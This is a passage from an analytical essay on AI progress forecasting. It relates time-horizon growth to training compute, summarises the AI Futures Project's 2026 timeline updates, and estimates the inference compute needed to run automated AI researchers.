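The parameter β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

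A comparison of different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 tested part of the model. The logarithm of time horizon rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. The sizes within each family differed mainly in pretraining compute, so this is evidence about pretraining and can't show whether RL compute has the same slope.

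Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend.

METR's later measurements don't fit the model easily. The doubling time of time horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6, which under the model would require compute to have grown nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Early scaling of RL, which took little compute, could explain the difference, but so could METR's changes to its tasks or AI help with research. Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI help by assuming that compute is what limits research.

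The AI Futures Project's model includes AI help but uses the same single measure of training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated time horizons to set a requirement for its Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The requirement is in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. Earlier forecasts, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, based their requirements on the human brain. Cotra's report gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence.

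In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain above 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Because this simple version needs no FLOP figures, it avoids the accounting error, but it also doesn't account for the possibility that cheap RL scaling runs out.

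The full model still converts effective compute into ECI points along a straight line, although a note in its developers' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that a single training compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught". The model also assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland lengthens his own forecast partly because data could be a bottleneck. Halstead notes that the model doesn't account precisely for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could make progress unusually fast in 2026.

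The November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is much more aggressive. From METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, they concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

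None of the forecasting methods in their summary separates RL from pretraining. Some extrapolate research taste, self-reported uplift, the share of tasks AI automates at Anthropic, or the extra uplift from each ECI point. Another keeps only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. The simpler methods mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods use the same recent Anthropic data.

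Separating the stages could move these dates in either direction. If environments are the bottleneck, capable coding agents can build more of them, and a developer can start another RL run on the same base model. If the base model is the bottleneck, every large improvement has to wait for a pretraining run that may take several months. In August the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading model's training run, which somewhat slowed the progress it projects after coding automation. The time retraining takes depends on which stage the developer has to repeat.

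### The compute needed to run the researchers

Automated research requires compute for inference as well as training. If RL improves models largely by teaching them to use long answers, as Ord argues, some of the compute requirement moves from training to inference. A model might meet the training requirement but still be too expensive to run in as many copies as it would take to replace a research staff.

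Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and took 1e26 FLOP to train. One copy writing 50 tokens a second for a year produces 1.6 billion tokens and uses 3.2e20 FLOP. Running 10,000 copies for a year takes 3.2e24 FLOP, about 3% of the training compute. If the model needs ten times as many tokens to do the same work, the developer has to run 100,000 copies, which takes 32% of the training compute.

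Relative to training, running the copies requires much more compute when measured in chip time than in FLOP. With generation at 5% utilisation and training at 40%, as in the earlier illustration, each inference FLOP takes eight times as long as a training FLOP. Running the 100,000 copies for a year would then take about two and a half times as much chip time as the whole training run. This excludes the copies' experiments, which could easily need more chips than the copies themselves.

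A developer planning to run a large automated staff therefore has a reason to keep pretraining a model even after it is good enough to do the work. If another 1e26 FLOP of pretraining let the same model do the work with a tenth of the tokens, the compute saved would match the extra training compute after three and a half years when measured in FLOP, but after about five months when measured in chip time.

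Some forecasting models already include part of this compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE treat compute for running AI workers and compute for experiments as separate inputs, but both still express the training requirement as a single number. Whitfill and colleagues exclude inference from their compute data. Outsiders have had little data for calibrating such models, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.
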